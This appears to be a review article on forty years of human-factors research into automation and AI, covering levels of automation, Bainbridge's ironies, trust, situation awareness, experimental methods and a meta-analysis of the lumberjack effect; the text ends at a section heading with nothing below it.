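# Human-factors research on automation and AI: what forty years of studies found about performance, trust and design

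## What is human-factors research on automation, and where did it come from?

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with technology and work systems, and the design of both to suit human abilities and limits. Its practitioners treat person and machine as one system and ask how well the two perform together. Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. This definition covers AI systems, autopilots and thermostats. It also covers alarms, since a warning device does monitoring that someone would otherwise have to do, as Wiener and Curry (1980) pointed out in *Flight-Deck Automation*.

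The discipline took shape during the Second World War, when armed forces introduced radar, sonar and faster aircraft more quickly than people could learn to handle them. De Winter and Hancock (2021), in *Why human factors science is demonstrably necessary*, describe anti-aircraft gunners who could not track fast-moving planes, and pilots who made serious landing errors because of cluttered cockpits and confusing altimeters. The older remedy was to fit the person to the machine through selection, training and fixed procedures. Human-factors researchers proposed changing the machine as well. In the 1960s and 1970s, computers entered control systems, and operators who had steered a process by hand now watched displays, gave the computer occasional instructions and stepped in when something failed. Engineers call this supervisory control, and much of the research on automation concerns people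 doing it.

### The basic terms, on one hospital ward

Suppose a hospital installs a system that flags worrying symptoms, forms a diagnosis, recommends a treatment and delivers the drug through an infusion pump. These four jobs correspond to the four stages of automation in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

| Stage | What the system does on the ward | What the staff still do |
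|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Reads the monitors and flags a fall in blood pressure | Work out what the fall means |
| Analysing information | Combines the signs into a diagnosis | Choose a treatment |
| Choosing an action | Recommends a drug and a dose | Approve the order and set the pump |
| Carrying out the action | Runs the pump | Watch, and step in if something goes wrong |

A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. The hospital might let the system collect every reading but still have a nurse start the pump. The degree of automation is how much of the task the machine does. It rises when the machine's part extends to later stages or when the machine has more authority within a stage, as when a pump starts without waiting for a nurse to confirm the dose. Parasuraman and colleagues meant the scheme as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. They reasoned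 that the decision needs care because automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing it. They proposed judging each option first by its effects on the people involved, then by matters such as the reliability of the equipment.

Jamieson and Skraaning agree with another researcher, David Kaber, that models like this one, built on stages of human information processing, may fail to describe how operators behave in complex plants, so their predictions may not match what observers see. The stages are still a convenient way to say which part of a job a machine has taken over.

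Routine performance is how well the ward's staff and system do together while the system works, as it does on most nights. Failure performance is how well the staff do when the system stops or makes a mistake. Automation tends to lower workload, the demand a task makes on a person's limited mental capacity. It may also lower situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the system, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A nurse may know that the pump is running but not that the dose has doubled since midnight, or where the patient's blood pressure is heading. She is out of the loop if she has stopped following the process closely enough to step in well. When the pump stops and she has to resume the task by controlling the dose by hand, this is called a takeover.

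Complacency is checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. A nurse who glances at a nearly faultless pump once an hour may be checking it often enough, so nobody can call her complacent without knowing how often such pumps fail. Automation bias is giving a system's output too much weight and contrary evidence too little. It can lead to omission errors, such as a doctor missing an infection because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, such as a doctor giving the wrong drug because the system recommended it.

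Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in the current situation. A doctor might sensibly trust the system's diagnosis of a common infection but doubt its diagnosis of a rare disease. With the symptom alarm, researchers distinguish reliance, taking no action while the alarm is silent, from compliance, acting when it sounds. Staff who have heard many false alarms may comply very little but still rely on its silence. Transparency is information, available during use, about the system's current state, limits and confidence, such as a note that tonight's diagnosis rests on a single doubtful sensor. A guardrail is a requirement meant to prevent harm that applies to the design, testing or use of an AI system, such as a rule that the pump may not start a new drug without a nurse's confirmation.

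### From the radar watch to the flight deck

The field's first problem with monitoring came from radar. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer step around a blank dial and respond whenever it made a double-length jump, and they missed more of the jumps as the session went on. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, concluded from this line of research that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. That claim goes further than the experiments, which show detection getting worse over time. De Winter and Hancock write more cautiously of a risk that operators fail to stay attentive. Both views imply that people are poorly suited to jobs that consist of waiting for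 a rare fault.

In 1951 Paul Fitts, an American psychologist who had studied pilots' errors, listed what people and machines each do better, so that designers could assign tasks accordingly. He credited people with better judgement, for instance, and machines with better performance on repetitive routine work. The list became famous and later drew criticism. Wiener and Curry called such comparisons clichés, and Bainbridge objected that they leave out how person and computer are to work together, and how the person is to keep up skill and motivation once the machine has taken over some of the work. Researchers also disagree on the criteria for dividing the work, a practical difficulty that Janssen, Donker and colleagues, in *History and future of human-automation interaction*, take from a later analysis by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The most efficient division on an ordinary day may be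 a poor one in an emergency. Some researchers responded by replacing the fixed division with adaptive automation, in which the system takes on or hands back tasks from moment to moment as the person's load changes. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) recount the history of this approach in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*.

Sheridan had come to automation through machines that worked in places people could hardly go. A vehicle on Mars needs some control of its own because the pictures reaching its operator on Earth are many minutes old. Under the sea, the problems were murky water, depth and danger to divers. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms under different degrees of automation. With such systems, an operator could teach an arm to unscrew a nut, store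 the sequence of movements and later run it with one button.

The report is best known for a ten-level scale of who decides and who acts. In the infusion pump example, the nurse works out and sets the dose alone at the lowest level. At successively higher levels, the computer suggests several doses, suggests only one, delivers that dose if the nurse approves, or delivers it unless she objects in time. At the top level, it chooses and delivers the dose without consulting or telling anyone. The scale let people describe automation by degree instead of as simply present or absent. But it combined all parts of the work in a single ranking, so a system that was excellent at diagnosis but had no control of the pump had no obvious place on it. The four stages of 2000 fixed this by giving each part of the work its own scale.

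By 1980 microprocessors had made it feasible to automate a large part of flying. Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center accepted that this brought benefits. They reported that accidents in which airliners flew into terrain fell dramatically after the US Congress required ground proximity warnings in 1974, though they gave no figure. Airlines also had a strong financial motive, since a 3% saving on fuel could have raised one large US airline's profits by 23%. But Wiener and Curry asked whether a function should be automated merely because it could be, and they suspected that cockpits might already have passed the best level of automation.

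Their evidence was a set of accidents and incidents. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had not come on. They did not notice the autopilot disengage, and the aircraft spiralled slowly into the ground, although the instruments were working and an altitude alert had sounded. In another case, a Nord 262 leaving Los Angeles had a device that detected a loss of engine power on take-off and turned the propeller blades edge-on to the air, so that a hurried crew would not shut down the wrong engine. A broken hydraulic hose set it off on the right engine, which was sound. This led the crew to make the error the device was meant to prevent. They shut down the left engine, which was also sound, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

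Cases like these show what can happen, but not how often it does or whether the same crews would have had fewer accidents flying by hand. Wiener and Curry also warned that their short summaries simplified complicated causes. They knew of no accident in which investigators had named loss of skill as a contributing factor. Their evidence for it came from reports by people who trained pilots, including a manager who had doubled part of the training time for first officers moving from the highly automated L-1011 to the older Boeing 707. So they devoted much of the paper to research questions, such as how fast manual skills fade, whether people need time to warm up when they go from watching to controlling, and whether moderately reliable equipment is the most dangerous kind because it seems dependable but still fails often enough to matter.

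### Bainbridge's ironies, step by step

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the best-known account of these worries in a five-page paper on process plants. She described ironies, which she defined as combinations of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one would expect. She argued that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove the operator from the system. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble in operation. And when designers automate everything they know how to automate, the operator is left with the remaining tasks, whether or not they suit a person or belong together.

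Two kinds of work remain: watching that the automatic system runs correctly, and taking over (or calling someone who can) when it does not.

Bainbridge first considered what happens when an operator has to take over from automation. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting by hand, he makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target, while a beginner's output swings above and below it. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a beginner again when he has to take over. By then the plant is already malfunctioning, and controlling it takes more than ordinary skill. His knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. People also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a weak substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated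 plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

Besides skill, the operator needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who suddenly has to switch from monitoring to controlling the process has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

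Bainbridge argued that monitoring is also difficult. Vigilance studies had shown that people cannot watch for rare faults, so an automatic alarm must do it, and then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant uses a computer precisely to decide faster than a person and take more into account. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see why that judgement should settle a disagreement. Bainbridge called this an impossible task and the general result a paradox, because automation leaves the operator with a job that only someone in continuous control could do.

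Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she argued that training should teach general strategies. Where a process can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because crews can miss a quiet failure. Wiener and Curry had described a Boeing 707, cruising at 36,000 feet, whose autopilot disengaged so gently that the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge suggested that perhaps the final irony is that the plants that run best, with hardly any need for intervention, may need the most spending on training.

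Bainbridge ran no experiment for the paper. Her evidence for the difference between skilled and unskilled operators came from several studies of process control, and her evidence for the limits of attention came from laboratory work. She inferred the decline of skill in plants from what psychologists knew about practice and memory, and cited no study that tested the same operators before and after automation. She called the problem of the next generation of operators a concern. Her point about checking a faster computer rests on argument alone. On how operators feel about such work, she had an anecdote about a plant where managers had to be present at night or the staff would switch the process to manual, and a preliminary study of correlations between the design of control systems and operators' health.

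The experiments on computer help that she reviewed had mixed results. In one, operators performed worse with the aid because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people did better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. The paper therefore does not support the view that automation generally makes matters worse. It is better read as a set of well-argued predictions, which other researchers then had to test.

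The paper has been influential. *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, an editorial in *Ergonomics* marking the paper's fortieth anniversary, reports 1,185 citations in one index and 2,826 in another. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) take an irony to be a solution that makes the problem worse, and apply the paper's idea to their own discipline's standard remedies, which are training, procedures, design and more automation.

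### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Wiener, Curry and Bainbridge had written mostly about how automation affects people. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley examined what people do with automation, and sorted it into four categories that researchers still use: use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

Use means that an operator voluntarily switches automation on or off. Airline crews who regularly turned off the autopilot to keep up their manual flying skills were using it in this sense. Misuse means relying too heavily on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. A doctor who signs off on a system's diagnosis without opening the patient's chart is misusing the system.

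Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. In one of Wiener and Curry's cases that fits this definition, the ground proximity warning sounded three times on the approach, but the captain landed 61 knots above the proper speed and ran off the end of the runway. Parasuraman and Riley identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. But the accident investigators blamed this captain's complete unawareness of his speed and descent, so a pilot can fail to act on a warning for reasons other than distrust.

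Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people around it, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product. An example would be a hospital that buys an infusion system and halves the night staff without settling who will notice a wrong dose. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. What looks like a nurse's carelessness in an accident report may therefore be the consequence of a management decision made a year earlier.

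### Who did the research, and how it came to AI

The researchers came from several professions. Bainbridge and Fitts were psychologists, Sheridan was an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Riley worked for Honeywell, a maker of control equipment. Bainbridge cited work from NASA, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board and Risø, the Danish national laboratory where Jens Rasmussen studied how operators think. The military paid for much of the research. In his part of the history by Hancock and colleagues, Parasuraman credits a US Navy programme on intelligent cockpits with supplying the experiments that adaptive automation had lacked.

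Accidents did much to determine which questions researchers asked. The usual response to a serious crash was to add a warning for the condition that had caused it, and by 1980 Wiener and Curry could count 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the 747. The excess of alarms then became a research topic. *Human Factors of Flight-deck Automation*, by Boehm-Davis, Curry and Wiener, records a meeting NASA held for researchers and industry to discuss whether crews' manual functions should always be automated. The Federal Aviation Administration was involved in another workshop, which produced *Flight deck automation* and whose invitees included people responsible for certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. As a result of this history, much of the classic evidence concerns carefully selected professionals with long training, in industries that investigate their failures.

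The users of automation have since changed. Janssen and colleagues searched fifty years of a single journal, the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*, and found 218 articles on automation among 3,249. The 1980s had the most, at 82, but that count is less meaningful than it seems because many early articles were about computerised psychological tests. The team found a more informative trend by reading titles and abstracts: a shift toward machines that act in the physical world and people with no training in operating them. Unlike a pilot, a driver who buys a partly automated car has not trained in a simulator and may know little about the system's limits.

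Chatbots and other products of machine learning extend that trend. In 2021 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the subject for the Air Force in *Human-AI Teaming*. It kept the older concerns about situation awareness, trust, transparency and training, and listed the research still needed on each when the machine is an AI system. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the profession's main body in the United States, now cites forty years of evidence in support of guardrails for AI.

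## How do researchers find out which features of a system help or harm its users?

Researchers run experiments to find out how much a particular feature of a system matters. They keep the task the same, change one feature, let people get used to the system, and then make it fail. Bainbridge's predictions could not show how much a single feature matters, and neither could the accidents Wiener and Curry described, because each had several causes.

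Suppose researchers want to know whether a hospital's infusion pump should wait for a nurse to confirm each dose. They recruit nurses, randomly assign each one to a pump that waits or a pump that starts by itself, and give everyone the same simulated patients. For several hours the pumps work perfectly. Then the system orders a wrong dose, and the researchers record how many nurses in each group notice and how long they take. Because the nurses were assigned at random, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the pumps rather than to differences between the nurses.

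Researchers can vary many other features in the same way. Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman (2015), in *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration*, sorted the ones that matter in nuclear control rooms. Some belong to the automation, such as its reliability and modes of operation. Others concern the division of work or outside influences such as training, task load and the display. They assumed that designers would make automation as reliable as possible and deal with any bad effects on the operator by other means. If so, designers can use experiments on reliability mainly to anticipate problems, and experiments on displays or the division of work to look for remedies.

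Researchers need the period of trouble-free use because people treat a system differently once they depend on it. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts operate. Participants steered the arm by hand, followed a guidance line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow the line for them. They practised for several hours with faultless automation and completed six good trials. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, and the line led the arm into a table. The researchers also disabled the warning that the arm was close to a hazard. People who steered by hand received the wrong coordinates too, so the groups differed only in how much help they had been getting.

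### The model case

The best-known experiment of this type is reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Mica Endsley, an engineer who did much to define situation awareness, ran it with Esin Kiris. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system to help with it (a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a decision). They varied how much control the operator had, then measured situation awareness and how long people took to decide after the expert system failed.

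People with low awareness were slower to decide after the failure, and the level of control strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including fading skill, poor vigilance and changes in feedback. They concluded that the most likely cause was people's shift from actively working on the problem to passively following a solution they were given.

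The researchers set the level of control themselves, so they had good grounds for saying that it affected awareness. The evidence that lower awareness made people slower is weaker, because the researchers did not set awareness directly. Being less involved could have separately made people less aware and slower.

Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, extended the approach to ten levels of automation. Thirty university students watched coloured boxes drift towards the centre of a screen. They received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them reach the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. The researchers divided the task into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined each level by whether the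 student, the computer or both performed each function. In "batch processing", for example, the student planned and chose the targets and the computer eliminated them.

The students did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed control back three times, at random moments, for one minute. In the other two, the simulation froze three times while the students answered questions about what was going on. When the computer helped carry out actions but left the planning to the students, they dealt with considerably more targets than they did by hand. They dealt with fewer when it also helped generate strategies. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley added that people were slowest to recover from a failure when the system had let them line up tasks in advance, an effect that measuring ordinary performance alone would have missed.

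The experiment also has weaknesses common in this literature. The participants were students playing something like a video game. If each did only four trials, there were 60 failure trials across the ten levels, or about six per level. The students went through six failures, so after the first they knew they might have to take control at any moment. Because the researchers tested awareness and recovery in separate trials, they could not directly observe whether a student who had lost track of the situation just before a failure was also slower to recover from it.

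### What the measures capture and what they miss

The most direct measures are how many people detect a failure and how fast they respond. Researchers can't tell from either why someone missed a failure, and response time can mislead when many people never respond. If only the five quickest nurses out of 20 notice that a pump is giving the wrong dose, their average time may look excellent. Researchers therefore need to report both numbers and count unnecessary interventions, since a nurse who stops the pump every ten minutes will catch every fault. They can use signal detection theory to measure separately how well people distinguish faults from normal operation and how readily they act.

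Many researchers measure situation awareness with Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze a simulation at a random moment, hide the displays and ask participants about the situation, then compare the answers with the simulator's record. In an air-traffic experiment that Wickens described, researchers asked controllers about the relative altitude of a particular flight.

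With SAGAT, people do not have to judge their own awareness, which is difficult because they cannot report what they have failed to notice. But the freeze interrupts the task, and the test depends partly on memory. A controller who does not remember an altitude may still know where to find it. The researcher also chooses the questions, so a high score shows only that people knew what the researcher thought important.

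Questions can also be too easy. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) asked people supervising delivery drones 18 awareness questions per trial, and they answered between 92.6% and 96.3% correctly, depending on the condition. Scores this high leave little room for a better design to show an improvement, a problem called a ceiling effect. The supervisors had few decisions to make, mainly whether to pause deliveries, so there may also have been little for them to lose track of.

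Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. The index is easy to administer and can reveal strain before performance suffers. But people give the ratings from memory, and a single rating for a whole session can hide a short overload. For example, Endsley cited work by Wiener in which pilots reported that automation left their workload the same or higher in the critical phases of flight, which could be hidden by an average over a long, quiet flight.

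Eye tracking shows what people look at, for how long and in what order, without interrupting them. But someone can look straight at a number and fail to register it, so the method can't show what people take in. Researchers also need to know roughly how often a person should look. Wickens uses a model in which people look more at things that stand out, change often or matter to the task, and less at things that take effort to reach. It predicts that people will rarely check a slow-changing display at the edge of the workspace, even if they value its information.

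Trust questionnaires measure an attitude. In 2000, Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published one of the most popular, in which people use a seven-point scale to rate twelve statements about a system's reliability, deceptiveness and similar qualities. The score alone cannot show whether people's trust matches how reliable the system actually is. Researchers also have to observe whether people act on their trust, because a nurse who distrusts a pump may still rely on it when there is no time to check it.

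Since each measure has gaps, researchers often combine several. The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested 24 aviators on a set of simultaneous flying tasks, with automation that adjusted to their workload. The researchers varied whether the display explained what the automation was doing and whether the pilot or the system decided when to hand over tasks. Each aviator tried all four combinations, and the researchers collected performance data, workload ratings, heart and eye measurements, and SAGAT scores. Oxstrand and colleagues recommend objective performance measures as the most direct evidence, but they also recommend subjective measures, partly to detect ceiling effects, since two operators may both catch every fault while one of them is close to exhaustion.

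### The first-failure problem

In the Army study, each pilot could serve as his or her own comparison, which removes much of the variation between people and makes a small sample more informative. This design works well for studying workload but badly for studying surprise, because a participant can be surprised only once. Wickens argues that people respond especially poorly to the first failure because they do not expect it at all. After that, they know the system can fail and probably watch it more closely.

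Researchers therefore have to choose between realism and quantity of data. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) is a driving-simulator study of silent failures, in which the automated driving system stops coping without alerting the driver. Each participant experienced one practice failure and then six more in the experiment. The practice was meant to reduce differences in previous experience, and six failures per person provide far more data than one. But the participants had been told and shown that the system fails, so the results may overstate how well drivers would respond if their cars had worked without fault for two years.

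If researchers use only the first failure, each participant contributes one yes-or-no result. In a hypothetical experiment with 40 nurses, 20 nurses use each of two pump displays, and each nurse encounters one wrong dose.

| | Caught the wrong dose | Missed it | Share who caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old display | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| New display | 14 | 6 | 70% |

A simple 95% confidence interval shows how uncertain this difference of 30 percentage points is. The variance for each group is the share who caught the error times the share who missed it, divided by the number of people. That is 0.4 × 0.6 / 20 = 0.0120 for the old display and 0.7 × 0.3 / 20 = 0.0105 for the new one. The square root of their sum is 0.15, the standard error of the difference. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.30, from about 1 to 59 percentage points. So the new display might be hardly better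 than the old one, or it might more than double the number of errors caught.

This formula relies on an approximation that is rough for small groups, which Fisher's exact test avoids. The test treats the total number of nurses who caught the error, 22 of 40, as fixed. If the display made no difference, chance would split those 22 between the groups at least as unevenly as 8 and 14, in either direction, about 11% of the time (p = 0.11). The result is therefore not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, although the simple interval just excludes zero.

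The experiment is too small to show whether the displays are equally good. With twice as many nurses and the same percentages, the interval would still run from about 9 to 51 points. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 40% and 70%, researchers would need more than 40 nurses for each display. Many real differences are smaller, and detecting them would require hundreds. Such large studies are expensive when every participant is a trained pilot or nurse who spends hours in a simulator to provide one answer.

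A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of many studies, which reduces the uncertainty due to small samples. The best-known example in this field pooled 18 experiments on the degree of automation. Pooling cannot correct a flaw that the studies share. If most of them tested students or exposed participants to repeated automation failures, the combined estimate may be precise but may not apply to other users or to people who don't expect failures.

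### What accidents and field studies add

Accident investigations can uncover problems that nobody has thought to test in an experiment. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, flew into a mountain after a series of events that few researchers would have imagined. Endsley described how air traffic control offered the crew a different runway and they chose to fly by way of a beacon called Rozo, which their chart identified by the letter R. When they entered R into the flight management computer, the aircraft turned away from Cali because the computer's database used R for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá.

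The crew took more than a minute to notice and several more to work out what had happened. They turned back towards the correct course but kept descending. The computer display showed the route over the ground clearly but did not show the terrain below. Endsley found no sign that the crew knew how close they were to the ground until the proximity warning sounded. Researchers could draw several ideas to test from this one accident, such as using consistent names on charts and computers, or adding terrain to the display.

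Researchers can get beyond single cases by collecting evidence from many sources. For *Flight Deck Automation Issues* (1999), Ken Funk and colleagues compiled the concerns that people had raised about cockpit automation, then looked for evidence for and against each one in accident and incident reports, experiments and surveys. This helped them distinguish well-supported problems from those that people had mainly repeated to one another. But even a lot of evidence for a problem does not show how often it occurs, because the evidence depends on what investigators and researchers choose to examine and what pilots choose to report.

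To calculate a rate, researchers also need to know how often people used the system without incident. Suppose a safety agency has 90 reports of missed warnings with one cockpit system, which has flown nine million hours, and 30 with another, which has flown one million. The first system has three times as many reports, but its rate is 10 per million hours, compared with 30 for the second. Comparing these rates assumes that crews are equally likely to report a problem with either system.

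The same gap affects a figure Endsley presented as a reason for concern. In her review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, problems with situation awareness were a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents associated with human error. Because this is a share of accidents, it does not measure how often crews lose awareness, or how often they lose it and still land safely. If crews on most uneventful flights also lost track of something for a few minutes, the 88% would be much less informative.

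In field studies, researchers can observe or record trained people doing their real work, including the thousands of hours in which nothing goes wrong. They can see how people adapt a system to their needs, and whether an effect found in the laboratory lasts over months of use. But serious failures are rare, so even a long study may contain none, and researchers cannot ethically cause a wrong dose on a real ward to see who notices. Hospitals rather than researchers also decide which wards get a new system. If the best-staffed wards get it first, they may have fewer errors because of their staffing rather than the system.

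### Do complacency, awareness and trust explain anything?

Researchers also disagree about the concepts they use to interpret this evidence. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that many of these concepts are folk models, everyday labels that sound like scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency. They objected that such a label replaces one broad term with another instead of breaking it into things researchers can measure, that no observation could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations far from those in which it arose.

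Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to concentrate on characteristics of performance and make fewer claims about hidden states of mind. For example, an accident investigator might conclude that a crew was complacent because it missed a falling airspeed, then explain the miss by the crew's complacency. This circular explanation can end the inquiry before anyone asks why the display made the change so hard to see. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker adds that describing failings inside operators and organisations is a poor way to understand how very safe systems drift gradually into failure.

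In 2008 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, who had proposed the four stages of automation, defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. Citing a large body of experiments, they argued that these states are distinct from performance, useful for diagnosis, and measurable through behaviour, physiology and ratings. A designer who looks only at performance may choose the wrong remedy, because an operator who misses a fault from overload may need less to do, while one who misses it because she is out of the loop may need more.

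The charge of circularity is convincing when researchers infer a mental state from the accident it is supposed to explain. It applies to Endsley's 88% if the reviewers judged awareness partly from the fact that the crew had made an error. Endsley and Kiris avoided this problem by measuring awareness separately from decision time, so they could have found that the two were unrelated. Researchers can also study complacency without circularity if they decide in advance how often a person should check a system of known reliability, and then count the checks.

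The reply is less successful in showing that these states cause good or bad performance. Wickens acknowledges that, in the pooled experiments, the loss of awareness at higher degrees of automation was statistically significant but weak, and that a correlation with performance does not prove causation. In his air-traffic example, controllers with an extra display of aircraft altitudes had higher SAGAT scores, and the improvement was larger when the automated adviser was fully reliable than when it sometimes failed. But the display helped performance only a little in routine work and a lot at the first failure. A plausible explanation is that awareness matters most when something goes wrong, but if a theory allows awareness to rise without much effect on performance, its proponents have to predict beforehand when the effect will appear.

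*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) notes that operators can make poor decisions even with excellent awareness. Defenders of the concept can take this as evidence that awareness is more than another name for performance. Critics can answer that if people with good awareness make both good and bad decisions, an awareness score may not help much to predict what someone will do. Whether awareness helps predict behavior probably depends on how specific the claim is. Saying that a nurse "lacked awareness" predicts little, but it is easy to test the claim that a nurse who does not know that the dose has doubled will not reduce it.

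Studies in more realistic settings partly support the critics. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt human-factors models because the models did little to predict performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies. Some of that work was their own and not yet published, and a model's failure in a nuclear control room doesn't show that all its concepts are meaningless. Still, predicting performance in realistic work is a harder test than finding correlations in a laboratory game, and the field has passed it less often.

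Other researchers keep the concept of situation awareness but no longer locate it in one person's head. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a reply to a later paper by Dekker, argues that whole systems lose situation awareness, not individual people. On this view, the Cali crew's mistake also involved a chart and a database that used the same letter for different beacons. This approach addresses one of Dekker's concerns by making it harder to blame an individual. It also makes awareness harder to measure, because freezing a simulator and questioning one pilot no longer captures all of it. Hollnagel and Dekker have since broadened their criticism to the discipline's habit of treating people as components of a work system.

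## Does automating more of a task make the outcome better or worse?

Automating more of a task usually improves results while the automation works, but in laboratory experiments it tends to leave people less able to cope when the automation fails. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. They disagree about whether it applies to trained crews in complex workplaces. *Absence of DOA [degree of automation] Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. If the effect is real, surgeons with the more automated version should work faster and more accurately when the system is right, and do worse than surgeons with less automation when it is wrong.

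### What 18 experiments found

The main evidence is a meta-analysis that members of this group published in 2014. They searched for experiments since 1990 that had compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task, and found 18. Few of the reports gave effect sizes, so the team used ranks instead of averaging effects as a meta-analysis normally would. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, with manual work at the bottom, and then ranked them again by outcome. Conditions tied on outcome if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

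Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. It compares every pair of conditions. A pair agrees if the more automated condition also has the higher outcome, and disagrees if it has the lower one. If C pairs agree, D disagree and T tie on the outcome, out of N pairs in all, then

tau = (C − D) / √(N × (N − T))

Suppose a hospital compares a manual infusion pump, a pump that suggests a dose and a pump that sets the dose itself. Nurses do significantly better with the third pump than with the other two, which do not differ. More automation goes with better performance in two of the three pairs, and the other pair is tied, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Tau would be 1 if performance improved with each increase in automation and −1 if it worsened with each increase. It measures the direction and consistency of a trend but not its size, so it could be the same whether the third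 pump prevented one error in a hundred or half of them.

The team averaged the taus for each outcome, giving every experiment equal weight.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | .291 | .042 |
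| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The negative value for workload is an improvement, because it means people found the work easier, but the other two negative values mean worse outcomes.

The benefit to routine performance is by far the most secure of these results. Twelve of the 16 experiments found it, three found no difference and one found the opposite. The drawbacks are less certain. Performance after a failure got worse with more automation in five of nine experiments. Awareness fell in five of 11, did not change in four and rose in two. The team also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values, leaving only routine performance on the main task below the usual threshold of .05. The workload result is weaker than reported even with a one-tailed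 test, because the published test statistic (t = −1.284, from 12 experiments) corresponds to a p of about .11, not .056.

The method may also have hidden real effects, because it treated every non-significant difference as a tie. This discards information, particularly in small experiments, and the team acknowledged that they might have underestimated the trends as a result. For the awareness result, the team counted omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness, so in some experiments "awareness" was partly another measure of performance. Dekker and Hollnagel had complained about this kind of circularity.

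The team's most specific claim is about the point where a system stops helping people understand the situation and starts choosing what to do about it. In the six experiments where the more automated condition crossed this point, tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for the return to manual control, so both the benefit and the harm looked larger. The team's explanation was that people who choose actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation and are better prepared to take over.

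That may be right, but the −.90 is based on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual control, and two of the four people who wrote the meta-analysis had worked on both. The team also looked for the pattern after seeing the data. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) describes another of the six experiments, by Crocoll and Coury, which adds some further support. When the automation was unreliable, people who got only information about the situation did better than people who got recommendations or both. This makes sense, because someone who gets a wrong description of a patient still has to think about the treatment, whereas they could simply follow a wrong recommendation.

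The team found no sign that other differences between the experiments mattered, such as whether participants were students or experts, how many tasks they had or what the display looked like. But with so few experiments, they could easily have missed an effect.

### Is the benefit worth the risk?

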